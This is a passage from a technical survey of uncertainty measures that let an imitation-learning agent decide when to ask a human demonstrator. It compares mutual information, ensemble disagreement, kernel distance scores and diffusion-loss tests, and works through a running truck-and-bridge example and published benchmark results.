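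For a trigger, conflict is mostly the right thing to measure, as the earlier discussion of D's two possible roads suggested. But the objection matters when choosing a threshold. Half a bit may look moderate on a scale from 0 to 1, but an imitator with that threshold and this uniform belief would never ask. The top-set rule doesn't have this problem. With 101 equally weighted candidates, one for each percentage from 0 to 100, an α of 0.005 keeps them all. The lowest probability that any candidate gives each action is then 0, so the imitator asks with probability 1.

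Mutual information can also change when the candidates shift together without spreading out, although it is expected to stay the same. Wimmer and colleagues compare a uniform belief over probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 with one from 0.45 to 0.85, and report 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Exact integration gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the measure does increase, but by much less than they report. The increase is defensible because, as in Jain and Bates's formula, a given difference in probability is easier to detect when outcomes are nearly certain.

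Mutual information cannot fall when beliefs spread out around the same average, contrary to what Wimmer and colleagues claim. It is the entropy of the forecast minus the candidates' average entropy. Spreading the candidates around the same average leaves the forecast and its entropy unchanged, and it cannot raise the candidates' average entropy because the entropy curve bends downwards everywhere. Wimmer and colleagues' example changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test this property.

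Some researchers prefer the variance version for these reasons. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) applies it to each possible outcome separately, which can be useful when there are more than two actions. If two equally weighted candidates disagree about which of two safe roads D takes but both rule out the bridge, the variance between them is 0.25 for each safe road and 0 for the bridge, so a designer can see that the doubt doesn't concern the dangerous action.

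*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) adopts this version and states that it avoids the violations Wimmer and colleagues describe. This version does remove the effect of location, but it still ranks conflict above complete ignorance, with a variance of 0.25 for the two opposite certainties and 0.083 for the uniform belief. It also doesn't help with the confident minority in the table, where the variance is 0.0099, about a quarter of the figure for the 70/30 case.

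Wimmer and colleagues' objection to adding the two parts together is harder to answer. The aleatoric part is an average over the learner's current beliefs, so it depends on the learner's ignorance. An imitator that considers "always left", "always right" and "fair coin" equally likely estimates the aleatoric uncertainty at 1/3 of a bit, although the true value must be 0 or 1. In their experiments with image classifiers, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three of four cases as the training set grew, even though the images hadn't changed. An imitator should therefore not take a high aleatoric estimate early on as evidence that the person acts at random.

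### When there are only a few models

The split assumes that the learner can average over all its candidates, but developers often train only five or ten networks and weight them equally. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that many combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty then cannot occur, whatever the networks predict. With $N$ networks, all the impossible combinations have an aleatoric part of at most $1/N$ bits, which is the range of confident predictions.

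Suppose five networks each predict either left or right with complete certainty. If they all agree, the mutual information is 0. If one differs from the rest, it is 0.72 bits, and if two do, it is 0.97 bits. No values in between are possible, so the ensemble can't represent a 1% chance that D always goes right, which would take 100 networks. An imitator with explicit posterior weights can assign that possibility any probability.

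The small ensemble also mislabels mild disagreement as mostly aleatoric uncertainty. If four networks are certain of left and the fifth gives right a probability of 10%, the total entropy is 0.141 bits, of which 0.094 count as aleatoric and only 0.048 as epistemic. Christensen and colleagues prove for two possible outcomes, and conjecture for more, that the aleatoric part must exceed the epistemic part when the networks' average forecast is very close to certain but not completely certain. They suggest that this partly explains a known problem, that the epistemic share shrinks as networks get bigger. In their experiments, that share fell to about 20% for the largest networks, and adding more networks to the ensemble raised it.

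### Whether two kinds of uncertainty are enough

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the entropy a model's forecast would have after unlimited data, and the average entropy of the current candidates. These can all differ, so mutual information is only an estimate of how far the forecast's entropy would fall with unlimited data. With the three candidates above, the estimate is 2/3 of a bit, but the entropy will actually fall by a full bit if the person always takes the same road and not at all if the person tosses a coin.

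They also tested this on simple models that allow exact calculation. The estimate could be far off with little data but improved as data accumulated. Even so, choosing data by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy, even in settings where total entropy better estimated the long-run fall. They explain that mutual information better estimates how much the next answer will reveal about the model's parameters. An imitator deciding whether to ask a single question needs that short-run estimate.

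Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty as the loss the learner expects from its best available action. This measure is the variance if the loss is the squared error of a single guess, and the entropy if it is the logarithmic penalty for a probability forecast. The value of a query is the expected reduction in loss. In the bridge example, the best action without asking has a 1% chance of being wrong. If a query carries a loss of 1 and a wrong turn a loss of 10, asking reduces the expected loss from a wrong turn by 0.1 that morning, so it isn't worthwhile. If a wrong turn carries a loss of 10,000, the reduction is 100 and asking is clearly worthwhile. This handles the confident minority better than a fixed threshold in bits, provided the designers can quantify the harm. Cohen and colleagues' imitator is meant for cases where they can't.

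Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, accept the focus on losses but keep the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They show that each loss produces its own aleatoric and epistemic terms, so the entropy and variance versions measure different quantities and don't contradict each other. On this view, choosing a loss also determines the measure, so a list of required properties is the wrong place to start.

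Their decomposition has a third term, the bias, which compares the average forecast with the true distribution. In the earlier example, the demonstrator always chooses A, but the only candidates give A probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. After seven answers, the mutual information falls to 0.003 bits, and the split treats nearly all of the remaining 0.92 bits of uncertainty as the demonstrator's randomness. With the logarithmic loss, the bias is infinite, because the forecast gives B a probability of about 1/3 and the demonstrator never chooses it. The imitator can't calculate the bias without knowing the demonstrator's policy. MacKay warned in 1992 that all his criteria assume the right hypothesis is among those considered, and that this might be their main weakness.

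## Estimating ignorance with trained networks

The top-set rule and mutual information both compare weighted candidate policies, but training a neural network on demonstrations produces only one policy. The usual solution is to train an ensemble of networks and treat them as equally weighted candidates. Newer methods use a single network and measure how far the current situation is from those in the demonstrations.

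### How a few networks stand in for a posterior

Networks with the same starting weights, data and training order would all turn out identical, so designers have to make them differ. In a deep ensemble, each network starts from its own random weights and sees the data in its own order. Designers can also give each network a resampled copy of the demonstrations, of the same size as the original and drawn with replacement. Each copy contains about 63% of the original examples on average, some of them more than once. Dropout takes the least computation. It uses a single network and switches off random units during training. If dropout stays on afterwards, each pass through the network gives a slightly different answer.

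A network that chooses between a few actions outputs a probability for each, so the earlier formulas apply, weighting the networks equally. Suppose five networks give left a probability of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 60%. The average is 82%, and the mutual information is 0.07 bits. The lowest probability is 60% for left and 5% for right, so an imitator that used the five networks as its top set would ask with the remaining 35% probability.

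Robot policies often output numbers such as a steering angle. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, trained five networks to drive a simulated racing car, each with its own starting weights and resampled demonstrations. Network $j$ outputs a pair of numbers $m_j$, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. If $\bar m$ is the average of the five outputs, their disagreement is the covariance matrix

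$$\Sigma \;=\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(m_j-\bar m)(m_j-\bar m)^{\top}$$

For steering alone, this is the ordinary variance. If the networks steer 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 on a familiar bend, the variance is 0.0002. If they steer −0.6, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 on an unfamiliar one, the average is still 0.10, but the variance is 0.172, 860 times larger.

Petrazzini and Antonelo reduce the matrix to a single score, $a^{\top}\Sigma\,a$, where $a$ is the action the car is about to take. They use it to penalize the car for entering unfamiliar situations. The score would need changing before it could trigger questions, because when the car is about to go straight without throttle or brake, $a$ is zero and so is the score, however much the networks disagree. Adding the variances of the two outputs instead would avoid this.

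### Asking an expert where the networks disagree

Methods that use ensemble disagreement to decide when to ask an expert grew out of DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in every situation the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. EnsembleDAgger, which Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer proposed in 2018, lets the learner act only if the ensemble's actions have low variance and their average is close to the expert's action. Otherwise the expert acts. The second condition requires the expert's choice at every step, so the method protects the system during training but doesn't save the expert any work.

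*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses disagreement to reduce the number of queries. After each test run, it passes every situation through a network 10 or 25 times with dropout on, then asks the expert only about the situations where the outputs vary most. In a car racing game, each version had ten rounds of training, repeated with five random seeds. When the expert labelled 20% of the situations, all five runs produced a car that could finish a lap, compared with two when the situations were picked at random. When the expert labelled 40%, random selection also succeeded every time, probably because consecutive frames are so similar that skipping some does little harm. The paper's text and table give different results for 10%. On a simulated running robot, DADAgger matched DAgger's performance with 10% as many queries, though neither method matched the expert.

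These experiments show that disagreement can identify useful questions, but querying a fixed percentage gives an imitator no point at which to stop asking, because there is always a most uncertain 10%, even after the learner has learned everything it needs. The expert also answers only after the run, too late to prevent a wrong turn. To hand over decisions, an imitator needs an absolute measure of uncertainty that it can check before acting. Haridas and colleagues leave this to future work.

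### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

Haridas and colleagues also observed the networks confidently predicting wrong actions. If all the networks make the same mistake, the learner doesn't ask the human, fails, returns to the same situation and again doesn't ask. In one experiment that started with no demonstrations, 30 of the 50 rounds failed in similar ways, and they suspect this loop was the cause. They conclude that the networks need some independence from one another.

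Varying the starting weights produces only some of the disagreement between networks that is used to estimate ignorance. Jain and Bates compared the disagreement caused by randomness in training with that caused by resampling the data. On four image or text tasks, resampling added 0.21 to 0.55 times as much disagreement as training randomness did. A deep ensemble, which varies only the training, recovered 83% to 94% of the disagreement from training randomness. These figures imply that it captured about 54% to 78% of the total from both sources.

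A designer could correct a uniform shortfall of that size by lowering the threshold. It is much worse if no member of the ensemble represents some plausible policy. This is why Cohen and colleagues demand a strong argument that an ensemble covers all relevant modes of the posterior, meaning clusters of policies that fit the data well and behave alike.

Suppose person D has always taken the right road with a loaded truck and the left road with an empty one, and that all loaded trips were in the morning. "Right when loaded" and "right in the morning" fit the records equally well. If one training run in twenty finds the first explanation and the rest find the second, an ensemble of five misses the first with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. On the first loaded trip in an afternoon, all five networks then agree on the left road, which has the weak bridge. The designers would need 59 networks for a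 95% chance of including the right explanation, and they don't know the one-in-twenty rate. Training also may not find explanations in proportion to their probability. Good average results on a benchmark aren't the argument that Cohen and colleagues ask for, because a missing explanation matters only in rare cases, which have little effect on the average.

### Disagreement that shrinks as networks grow

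Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes a further way to underestimate ignorance, which he calls epistemic uncertainty collapse. Suppose half of all trained networks are certain of left and the other half are certain of right. An imitator that compares single networks finds a mutual information of 1 bit on average over a large sample. If it instead compares groups of ten networks by their average forecasts, most groups are near 50/50, and the mutual information between the forecast and the choice of group falls to 0.08 bits. For groups of 64, it is about 0.01 bits. The networks are as divided as before and have learned nothing, but the division is now inside each group:

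$$\text{total disagreement} \;=\; \text{disagreement between groups} \;+\; \text{disagreement within groups}$$

As the groups grow, every group's average approaches the same forecast and the first term goes to zero.

Kirsch fitted networks to four noisy points on a sine curve and compared ten groups of them at a time. As the group size rose from 1 to 64, the measured uncertainty shrank, even far from the four points. He then divided 24 image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles into progressively larger groups, from 24 single networks up to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information fell on unfamiliar pictures of house numbers and became slightly worse at separating them from familiar pictures.

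Kirsch suspects that a large network acts like a group of smaller ones, because it averages over many internal units. An ensemble of large networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. He trained ten networks at each of several widths to recognize handwritten digits. The wider networks were about as accurate as the narrower ones, but they disagreed less with each other, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothes. Kirsch also extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network, and their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained wide networks. This fits his explanation, though he accepts that it isn't proof.

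In the digit experiment, the wider networks' scores were all lower, but they ranked clothes above digits slightly better. Asking a human about the most uncertain cases would have worked as well as it did with the narrower networks, while asking only above a fixed threshold in bits would have produced fewer and fewer questions as the networks widened. Designers therefore can't reuse a small model's threshold for a large one. The collapse in scores may also help explain the falling epistemic share that Christensen and colleagues found in larger networks, along with the limits they derived for small ensembles.

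### Distance from the demonstrations

A single policy can't disagree with itself, but its designers can check whether it has seen anything like the present situation. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, do this for robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Such a policy turns each situation into an embedding, a long list of numbers that it uses to choose its movements. Their method stores the rescaled embeddings $Z$ of situations from the demonstrations and compares the present embedding $z$ with them:

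$$u(z) \;=\; 1 - k(z,Z)\,\big(K_{ZZ}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}k(Z,z), \qquad k(z,z') \;=\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The kernel $k$ measures similarity, which is 1 for identical situations and falls towards 0 with distance. The length $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls. The matrix $K_{ZZ}$ holds the similarities among the stored situations, so that ten nearly identical demonstrations don't count as ten separate ones. The small number $\lambda$ allows for noise. With one stored situation and a $\lambda$ of 0.001, the score is 0.001 at that situation, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$, and 0.98 at twice that distance.

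The formula doesn't include the person's actions, so at a new fork it gives the same high score for D, who always takes the same road, and R, who tosses a coin. After one demonstration, it gives both the same low score. This is ideal for D. It also avoids the endless questions that entropy would cause for R, but one answer doesn't reveal R's odds. After $n$ demonstrations of exactly the same situation, the score is $\lambda/(n+\lambda)$, so a designer who wants more answers can raise $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the score takes nine answers to fall to 0.1, regardless of how much the person's choices vary.

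Keller and colleagues tested the score on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks for a robot arm. They began with policies trained on demonstrations of only three tasks, then added demonstrations over ten rounds. A stronger policy, trained on all ten tasks, replaced the human helper. It succeeded in about 80% of attempts, compared with 24% for the weaker policy at the start and about 50% after ten rounds. The table shows how much each score helped decide which of 500 starting situations to hand over. A value of 0 is no better than choosing at random, and 1 is as good as choosing with hindsight.

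| Measure | Policies needed | Choosing among all situations | Choosing within each task | GPU-minutes for 500 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, image and language part | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Kernel variance, movement part | 1 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 8.9 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 38.8 |
| Gaussian approximation | 2 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 13.8 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | none | 0.52 | 0 | none |

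Both kernel scores matched velocity-field disagreement, which compares the movements that two policies generate, and the faster one took about a fiftieth of the computing time. When the robot used the scores to request new demonstrations over 15 rounds, the faster kernel score added about 15 GPU-minutes, while velocity-field disagreement added about 15 GPU-hours, mostly for training the second policy.

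The last row shows that counting a task's demonstrations did as well as any of the uncertainty scores, so the benchmark mainly measures whether a score distinguishes untaught tasks from taught ones. Within a task, none of the scores helped much. After ten rounds, 44% of the variation in success came from differences between repeated attempts at the same starting situation, which no score could predict.

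To create clearer differences within tasks, Keller and colleagues altered the camera images, the instructions and other inputs, and trained the helper to cope with many of the changes. The slower kernel score then reached 0.46 within tasks, compared with 0.40 for the two-policy ensemble. However, unfamiliar inputs were not always more difficult, since mild image noise raised the wrist camera's score without any observed loss of success. When an object was partly hidden, the helper did worse than the policy it replaced.

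The method also depends on embeddings that distinguish different situations. When the robot's reported arm position was wrong by 3 cm, the faster kernel score detected nothing, while a separate score that used only the arm's reported state detected the error every time. The arm's state made up only eight of the 2,888 numbers used in the faster score. In the same way, a score that includes many details from a camera could miss a change in a truck's load.

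### Carrying one network's uncertainty through to the action

Another single-policy method estimates how much the action would change if the network's weights were slightly different. Many robot policies use flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement in $T$ small steps. To estimate the uncertainty of that movement, designers can treat the last layer's weights as drawn from a bell curve centered on their trained values and carry this uncertainty through all the steps.

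In *Coherent Moment Propagation* (November 2026), Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues showed that an earlier method, BayesDiff, wrongly treats the weights as independent of the movement they have produced so far. In the simplest case, each of the $T$ steps adds an error with a standard deviation of $\sigma/T$. If the errors were independent, their variances would add up to $T \times (\sigma/T)^2 = \sigma^2/T$. But the same weights produce every step, so an error to the left at one step is also an error to the left at the next. The errors themselves therefore add up, and the variance of the total is $(T \times \sigma/T)^2 = \sigma^2$.

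The corrected method keeps track of $P$, the variance of the unfinished movement, and of $C$, its covariance with the weights. If the weights have variance $S$, and $A$ and $B$ describe how one step responds to the movement so far and to the weights, then with single numbers in place of matrices

$$C_{\text{next}} = A\,C + B\,S, \qquad P_{\text{next}} = A^2P + 2AB\,C + B^2S$$

BayesDiff omits the contribution of $C$. In a small test with 100 steps, its variance estimate was 1/46 of the variance across 4,000 simulated draws of the weights, while the corrected method's estimate was within 1% of that variance. BayesDiff's estimate also halved each time the number of steps doubled. An engineer who increased the number of steps to get smoother movements would therefore make the robot appear more certain and, with a fixed threshold, make it less likely to ask.

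Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues report that their method matches or outperforms several others on three robot benchmarks. But the method considers only small changes to one trained network. If that network has learned "right in the morning", a bell curve around its last layer is unlikely to include "right when loaded", so the method doesn't meet Cohen and colleagues' condition.

### A guarantee for asking in unfamiliar situations

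Distance can also support a formal guarantee, but only under strong assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

The proof divides situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps but asks so rarely that most sections never get an answer. It guesses wrong about half the time. If each wrong guess has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 4 in a million chance of avoiding one, even though the mentor would never have caused one.

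To avoid this result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed, deterministic policy from a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. They also assume local generalization, which limits the harm from reusing the mentor's action in a different situation. If the mentor chose an action in situation $s'$, taking it in situation $s$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it has to measure distances perfectly.

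The later agent of Plaut and colleagues, which also has to earn reward, picks an action and then finds the nearest earlier query in which the mentor chose *that same action*. If the distance exceeds a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks at random occasionally to keep learning. Unlike the kernel score, this test takes the mentor's answers into account. If the mentor went left at a nearly identical fork and the agent now proposes right, the nearest example of "right" may be far away, in which case the agent asks even though the fork is familiar.

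The guarantee limits the total added risk to $L\varepsilon R$ if the underlying learner would disagree with the mentor at most $R$ times on average and each unasked mistake adds a risk of at most $L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the threshold for asking. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $R = 100$, the limit is 0.1. A smaller threshold lowers the risk but requires more queries. At a threshold of 0.001, covering a line of length 1 takes on the order of a thousand queries, and covering a square with sides of length 1 takes on the order of a million.

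Person R violates the assumption that the mentor is deterministic. With the distance test, the agent would still stop asking once it had a nearby example of each road, but the guarantee would no longer apply, and it doesn't cover how often the agent should choose each road. Local generalization can also fail. If the bridge holds 7.5 tonnes, loads of 7.4 and 7.6 tonnes are numerically close but have completely different consequences. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar jump in cancer risk between spots of 3 and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, and answer that a good encoding would place the two far apart. The problem then becomes finding such an encoding, which for the truck requires knowing about the bridge.

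### Credit for turning away coin tosses

Keller and colleagues point out that selective prediction, the usual test of uncertainty scores, can mislead. In this test, a model declines the cases with the highest scores, and researchers measure its errors on the rest. Declining inherently random cases also reduces the errors, so a score that detects only randomness can look like a good measure of ignorance.

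Suppose an imitator predicts a driver's choice at 100 forks. It knows the driver's habit at 60 of them, the driver tosses a coin at 30, and at 10 the driver has a fixed habit that the imitator hasn't learned. If it guesses right half the time at the other 40, it gets 80 right. Using one uncertainty score, the imitator declines to predict at the 10 forks with unknown habits. Using another, it declines at 10 of the coin tosses. Either way, it gets 75 of the remaining 90 right, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 83.3% and the two scores rate equally by this measure.

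With a perfect helper, both scores reach 85 out of 100, so assuming one doesn't solve the problem. With a realistic helper, such as a colleague who knows the driver's habits but can't predict how the coin will land, the first score still reaches 85, but the second stays at 80 on average.

Keller and colleagues therefore credit a score only for the helper's gain, which is the helper's success rate minus the policy's and can be negative. If chance affects both equally, handing over a decision whose outcome is random gains nothing on average. They say this reduces the undeserved credit but doesn't eliminate it. For example, a stronger policy may recover better from random slips, and a score that detects only randomness would then still earn some credit.

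In their results, the spread of a single policy's own sampled movements could have been mistaken, in a less careful test, for a measure of ignorance about which policy is right, which it can't represent. Before any demonstrations were added, it ranked the ten tasks partly by how many demonstrations each had, with a correlation of 0.64, because the policy's movements happened to vary more on tasks it had never seen. After ten rounds, the correlation was 0.21, while that of velocity-field disagreement was still 0.82.

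This mistake is harder to avoid when an imitator queries the demonstrator, because the demonstrator's answer is correct by definition. If researchers count agreement with the demonstrator as success, every query about a choice the demonstrator makes at random appears to have prevented an error. They need to measure the benefit of asking in another way, such as by whether the truck arrived safely or whether the answer improved the imitator's later predictions.

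## When a person with several habits looks like an unknown

Disagreement between networks is a misleading trigger when the demonstrator has several good ways of acting. Suppose either side of an obstacle is fine, and a person passes on the left (an action of −1) as often as on the right (+1). Five networks trained on the demonstrations each output one action. If three output +1 and two output −1, their average is 0.2 and their variance is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, the maximum for five such outputs. More demonstrations don't lower the variance, because every network has already learned that both actions are common and the outputs differ only by chance. An imitator that asks the person whenever the variance exceeds 0.5 will keep asking at this obstacle indefinitely.

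This happens with networks that draw an action at random from the habits they have learned, as many robot policies do. Five independent draws split 3 to 2 in 20 of 32 cases, 4 to 1 in 10, and agree in the other 2, so the variance averages 0.8.

The false alarm disappears if each network outputs the probabilities of both actions. With enough data, all five networks output 50/50, so the variance between their forecasts and the mutual information are both 0. The disagreement between these networks shrinks with more data, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. Networks trained on resampled copies of 100 demonstrations would typically differ from the average by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 demonstrations by about half a point.

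### Why the average hits the obstacle

The average of the five outputs, 0.2, is nearly straight ahead. Networks that learn by minimizing squared error, a common method for continuous actions, do this averaging internally. If the network outputs $a$, its expected error at the obstacle is

$$\tfrac12(a+1)^2+\tfrac12(a-1)^2 \;=\; a^2+1$$

The average squared error is smallest at $a=0$, where it equals 1. At $a=+1$, which is a good action, it equals 2. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that this kind of training produces the mean of the person's habits, which usually matches none of them.

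This failure is worse for a trigger than the false alarm, because all five networks output 0, the variance between them is zero, and the imitator drives into the obstacle without asking the human.

*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reproduced the failure on a real robot, which had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the middle. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left and half went right. A policy trained on squared error pushed the block straight ahead and failed in all 20 trials. The paper's method succeeded in 95% of trials. It learns how far each situation is from the goal and picks the movement that gets closest, so it never averages the two sides.

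Learning both habits is also hard. Many policies turn random noise into an action through a continuous function, and Datres and colleagues show that a smooth function can't give much probability to many separate habits. Suppose actions between −0.5 and +0.5 hit the obstacle, and a single random number from a standard bell curve decides which side the policy takes. Because the function is continuous, some values of the noise must produce actions that hit the obstacle. If the function's output changes by at most 10 for each unit of noise, those values span a range at least 0.1 wide, and with an even split between the sides, the policy hits the obstacle about 4% of the time. A function ten times as steep lowers this to 0.4%.

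Other policies first choose a hidden code and then compute the action from it. To preserve two equally common habits, the code must carry at least 1 bit of information about the action. A common training penalty increases with exactly this information, and Datres and colleagues prove that if the penalty is too strong, the code can't keep the habits apart. If three of five networks then keep only the right side and two keep only the left, the mutual information is 0.97 bits, and the false alarm returns even though the designers compare whole distributions.

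It is unclear how often robots face this problem. Datres and colleagues found little sign of several habits in standard simulation benchmarks, where policies trained on squared error remained competitive. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) similarly found that generative policies, which can represent several habits, beat squared-error policies only on tasks that need high precision, and had no large advantage on tasks that researchers had assumed to involve several habits. According to the paper, this is likely because the observations are so detailed, and the demonstrations so few, that the data hardly ever shows two actions for the same situation. A driver who comes to the same fork every morning soon provides many such pairs, so an imitator that stays in one job for years is more likely to face the problem than these benchmarks suggest.

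### Checking one action against the demonstrations

*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) avoids the false alarm by not comparing networks. Its example is an agent that has to get around a circle, given some demonstrations that go clockwise and others that go counterclockwise. An ensemble's outputs agree along either path and scatter far away from both, as they should. But they also scatter where the two paths split, even though the demonstrations cover that point well.

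Their robot uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until an action remains. To learn this, the network practices on demonstrated actions with noise added. Diff-DAgger reuses the exercise as a test:

1. The policy generates a plan for the next few moments.
2. The test adds random amounts of noise to the plan, and the network tries to undo it. The average squared error over many such attempts is the diffusion loss.
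3. The test compares this loss with the losses on the training data. A quantile level of 0.99 means that the loss counts as a violation if it exceeds 99% of them.
4. After K violations in a row, the robot hands over to the expert, who finishes the task.

Suppose the policy proposes +1 at the obstacle and a little noise turns it into 1.1. The network can easily recover +1, even though the person often chooses −1. With a lot of noise, the noisy action could have come from either side, so the loss rises. But it rises just as much for the demonstrations at that obstacle, which help set the threshold. This protection depends on how common such forks are in the training data. At a quantile level of 0.99, 1% of the training cases lie above the threshold, so if forks make up less than 1% of the data, all of them might lie above it.

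Lee and colleagues compared Diff-DAgger with an ensemble of five policies and with ThriftyDAgger, which adds an estimate of risk to ensemble disagreement. They trained each policy until it succeeded about half the time, ran 100 episodes per task, and checked whether the queries came in the episodes that failed. Each cell of the table gives the share of failing episodes with a query, followed by the share of successful episodes without one.

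| Simulated task | Diff-DAgger | Five-policy ensemble | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88%, 77% | 81%, 31% | 95%, 21% |
| Pushing, one expert | 83%, 92% | 100%, 11% | 100%, 2% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100%, 52% | 29%, 90% | 58%, 66% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68%, 82% | 22%, 27% | 26%, 31% |

They summarize the results with accuracy and the F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most failures and makes few needless queries. They report that Diff-DAgger's F1 was on average 42.7% higher than the ensemble's and 22.6% higher than ThriftyDAgger's, and that its accuracy was 38.4% and 32.8% higher. The scores they print for each task don't yield these averages. The F1 and accuracy columns appear to be swapped, and for the charger task the accuracies of the ensemble and ThriftyDAgger don't fit the rates above. Diff-DAgger still has a real advantage, though its exact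 size is uncertain. On the other three tasks, with the columns corrected, its average F1 is 0.84, against 0.58 for the ensemble and 0.66 for ThriftyDAgger, and its average accuracy is 0.83, against 0.57 and 0.58.

Mistaking habit for ignorance can lead to missed questions as well as needless ones. In the row with two experts, one turned the object clockwise and the other counterclockwise, so we would expect the ensemble to ask too often. Instead it asked too rarely and missed 71% of the failures. Lee and colleagues think this is because the ensemble's threshold came from the training data, where the experts' conflicting plans had already made the variance high. A designer tired of needless questions at the obstacle, where the variance was 0.96, might raise the threshold to 1. The imitator would then also stop asking on the unfamiliar bend in the earlier steering example, where the variance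 of the five networks' outputs was only 0.172.

The ensemble also did poorly with a single expert, asking for help in nearly every episode, so a mix of habits can't be its only problem. With two experts, its queries may have harmed training. After the final round, the policy that used camera images succeeded 59% of the time with the ensemble's queries, 71% with the same number of ordinary demonstrations, and 79% with Diff-DAgger's queries.

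All these figures measure how well a query predicts that the task will fail, not how little the robot knows about the demonstrator. A robot may have learned exactly how the expert holds a charger and still drop it, or it may succeed by a route the expert would never take. The test does penalize needless questions at a fork, because either choice leads to success, but it can't show whether the remaining questions concern things the robot hasn't learned.

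Later results were also less favorable. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the diffusion-loss test on four newer robot policies and two benchmarks, with thresholds set to target false alarms in 10% of successful episodes. The test caught 52% of failures on average, and between 16% and 86% depending on the policy and benchmark. The best method, which learns from labelled failures, caught 68%.

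Rao and colleagues' own score caught 66% and needs no extra computation. It measures how much the path from noise to finished action bends. The path is straight if only one action is possible, and bends if it has to turn towards one of several habits or if the situation is unfamiliar. The score may be good enough for predicting failure, but a robot that used it to decide when to ask a human would still ask at the obstacle.

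### Comparing what two policies would do from the same starting point

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) returns to comparing networks, but by their whole distributions instead of single actions. Its method, velocity-field disagreement, applies to the flow-matching policies described earlier. At each moment $s$ between 0 and 1, the network outputs a velocity, which gives the direction and speed for shifting the unfinished movement $x_s$.

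The derivation replaces mutual information with its upper limit, the average pairwise KL divergence between the networks. Computing that divergence directly takes far too long for a large policy. Römer and colleagues prove that it can be written in terms of the velocities $u_1$ and $u_2$ of the two networks:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2) \;=\; \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|u_1(x_s,s)-u_2(x_s,s)\big\|^2\Big]\,ds$$

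The expectation is over unfinished movements that the first network produces, and the result is in nats. For two networks that predict bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centers 2 apart, the integral gives 2 nats, which matches the standard formula. In practice, the method adds up the weighted differences at about ten moments and averages over several random starts and both orderings of the two networks.

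This removes the false alarm because both networks receive the same unfinished movement. Two networks that have each learned the 50/50 habit would shift it in the same direction, left if it already leans left and right if it leans right. The side depends on the random start, which both networks share, so their difference is 0. If one network has learned only left and the other only right, they shift the movement in opposite directions and the score is high.

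Römer and colleagues illustrate this with a small artificial problem in which every situation has two typical outcomes. They trained five networks on 4,000 situations from a ring-shaped region. The score was high only far from the ring, and it resembled how much the networks actually diverged from the truth.

They then tested velocity-field disagreement on ten simulated household tasks with three robot policies, measuring how well each uncertainty score ranked the tasks by failure rate, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Velocity-field disagreement scored 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for the three policies. The distance between separately drawn actions, which is open to the false alarm, scored 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12. Standard benchmarks may contain few forks, so this improvement could have other causes too.

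As a failure detector, the score had a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates in the earlier table) of 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs. Two detectors that react to unfamiliar observations had balanced accuracies of 58% and 54%, because the robot can often succeed despite an unfamiliar background.

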